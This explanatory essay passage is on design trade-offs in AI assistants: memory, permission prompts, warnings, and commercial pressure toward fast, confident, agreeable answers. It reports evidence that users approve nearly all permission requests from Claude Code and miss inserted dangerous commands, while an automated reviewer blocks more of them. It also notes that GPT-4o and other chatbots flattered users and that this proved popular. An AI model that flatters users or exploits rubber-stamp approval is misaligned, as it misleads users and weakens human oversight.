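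Part of the reason is that memory rarely came up. The team found moments that clearly involved it in only about 3.5% of sessions. The companion also often failed to use what it remembered. When one user mentioned relaxing to music the companion had recommended, it replied with general good wishes, although it could name the artists when asked directly. In sessions where users referred to something earlier and the companion picked up on it, satisfaction was noticeably higher (by 0.56 standard deviations). That result comes from only 48 sessions, and good conversations may have led to both the exchanges about earlier topics and the higher satisfaction.

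With the full history, the companion processed 22 times as much text as with the summary alone, and it took 3.3 seconds to reply instead of 1.9.

Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of relationship advice included an assistant with no memory, which Sumida and colleagues did not test. People found the assistant equally useful, competent and appropriate whether or not it had memory. After the first session, when the assistant had nothing to remember yet, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow its advice. The researchers suspect that its instructions to personalise answers caused this.

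### Memory that is off, limited or wrong

Averages can hide what some people lose when a chatbot has no memory. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, one participant whose chatbot remembered readings from a wearable device liked not having to explain so much about how they felt. Another, whose chatbot lacked this memory, wished it could find patterns in past conversations. The disabled users interviewed by Taheri and colleagues found it a burden to repeat the same needs in every chat.

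Some people lose very little when an assistant doesn't personalise its answers. Among the 20 ChatGPT users in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), memory was welcome when it saved effort, but some found personalisation unhelpful because they already knew what they wanted.

A faulty memory can create extra work for users. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of an AI companion, twelve people reported that the companion forgot things, and one had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day. Nine said that their corrections to its memory didn't last or that they eventually gave up correcting it.

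Limiting memory may be less of a sacrifice than turning it off. In the diary study, people were as satisfied when the companion had only a summary, and a summary is also easier for a user to read and correct than months of conversation. But it matters what the limit leaves out. The woman with the sore back could tell the assistant about her kidney disease again in a few seconds, but she may not think to mention it if she doesn't know that it affects whether she can take ibuprofen.

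### Questions and warnings that people stop reading

Requiring approval for each memory would add questions, and people tend to answer repeated questions without much thought. The best data come from Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Its manual mode asks permission before many actions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

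Most approval requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the tool and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for fewer requests. Still, the decline is a serious warning for any design that depends on frequent approval.

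Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may find more to change in a plan, but they evidently read some requests. Asking users to review new memories in an occasional list might therefore get more careful answers than interrupting them for each one. This is only an inference, since approving a memory differs from approving a command.

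Some warnings fail even the first few times people see them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 669 writers worked with AI versions of their own paragraphs. Some writers had to acknowledge a pop-up warning twice, such as a warning that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, 23.1% edited the AI's version and 57.8% preferred it to their own. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure.

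If a short notice takes three seconds to read and an error wastes an hour, the notice needs to prevent only one error in every 1,200 answers to save as much time as it takes. A bigger problem than the reading time is probably that people who get used to dismissing pointless notices will also dismiss an important one.

A notice that people heed can make them reject good information. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges led people to reject some correct answers. In the British experiment, a statement of purpose halved a chatbot's influence. Such a statement could also weaken a health service's chatbot that used accurate evidence to argue for vaccination. A disclosure rule that covered every persuader would therefore lead people to reject some good information.

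### What keeps people using an assistant

Companies can quickly see whether people return to an assistant, but the harm from a wrong answer may never show up in their data. This gives them a reason to prefer fast, confident and agreeable assistants.

Limited evidence suggests that a delay of minutes may drive people away, but a source passage that takes a moment to load probably won't. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it added a router, software that decides which model should answer each question. The Decoder reports that the router raised the share of free users who used the slower reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. According to an unnamed source, this reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because those models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI later dropped the router for free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan, though waiting times may not have been the only reason,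 since the slower models also cost more to run. In the diary study, differences of about a second had no visible effect on satisfaction.

Some users also like agreeable assistants. Information Age reported that members of an online community for people with AI partners were distressed when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which was known for flattering its users. These users aren't typical, but in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the flattering chatbot was also the most popular.

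Honest refusals may do less commercial harm than ratings of single answers suggest. People in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues disliked refusals even more than wrong answers. But their overall rating of the assistant, which covered trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again, did not clearly differ between assistants that refused and one that never did. Only people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the assistant that never refused. A company that trains its models on ratings of individual answers could therefore discourage honest refusals that do little harm to its product as a whole.

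False confidence is also a commercial risk. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues imagined a chatbot being highly confident and wrong, and said, "I would probably not use AI again." But the risk of losing users can discourage a company from showing false confidence only if users find out about the error.

### The case for convenience

Convenience is itself a benefit, and it can reach people whom more demanding designs leave out. OpenAI argues for memory on the grounds that people should be able to start from shared context rather than from scratch. The company cut the computing needed to offer its new memory to free users to about a fifth of what it was, so it could extend the feature to them.

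Interrupting users less often can also make a product safer. In Claude Code's automatic mode, software reviews each action and interrupts the user only when necessary. In a test, it blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Teams and companies that adopted it also completed about 25% more batches of code, although they may have been more productive anyway.

The same approach could spare people some of the checking in the table above. A program that tests links before the answer appears, like the one Rao and colleagues built, takes none of the reader's time. Software could also compare each sentence with its source and show the reader only the mismatches, though it would miss some errors.

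A company's checks on its own assistant work best when the company and the user want the same thing. Anthropic gains nothing when Claude deletes a customer's files, so it has good reason to build a check that prevents this. A company that earns money when its assistant recommends a more expensive painkiller has much less reason to build software that would block the sale.
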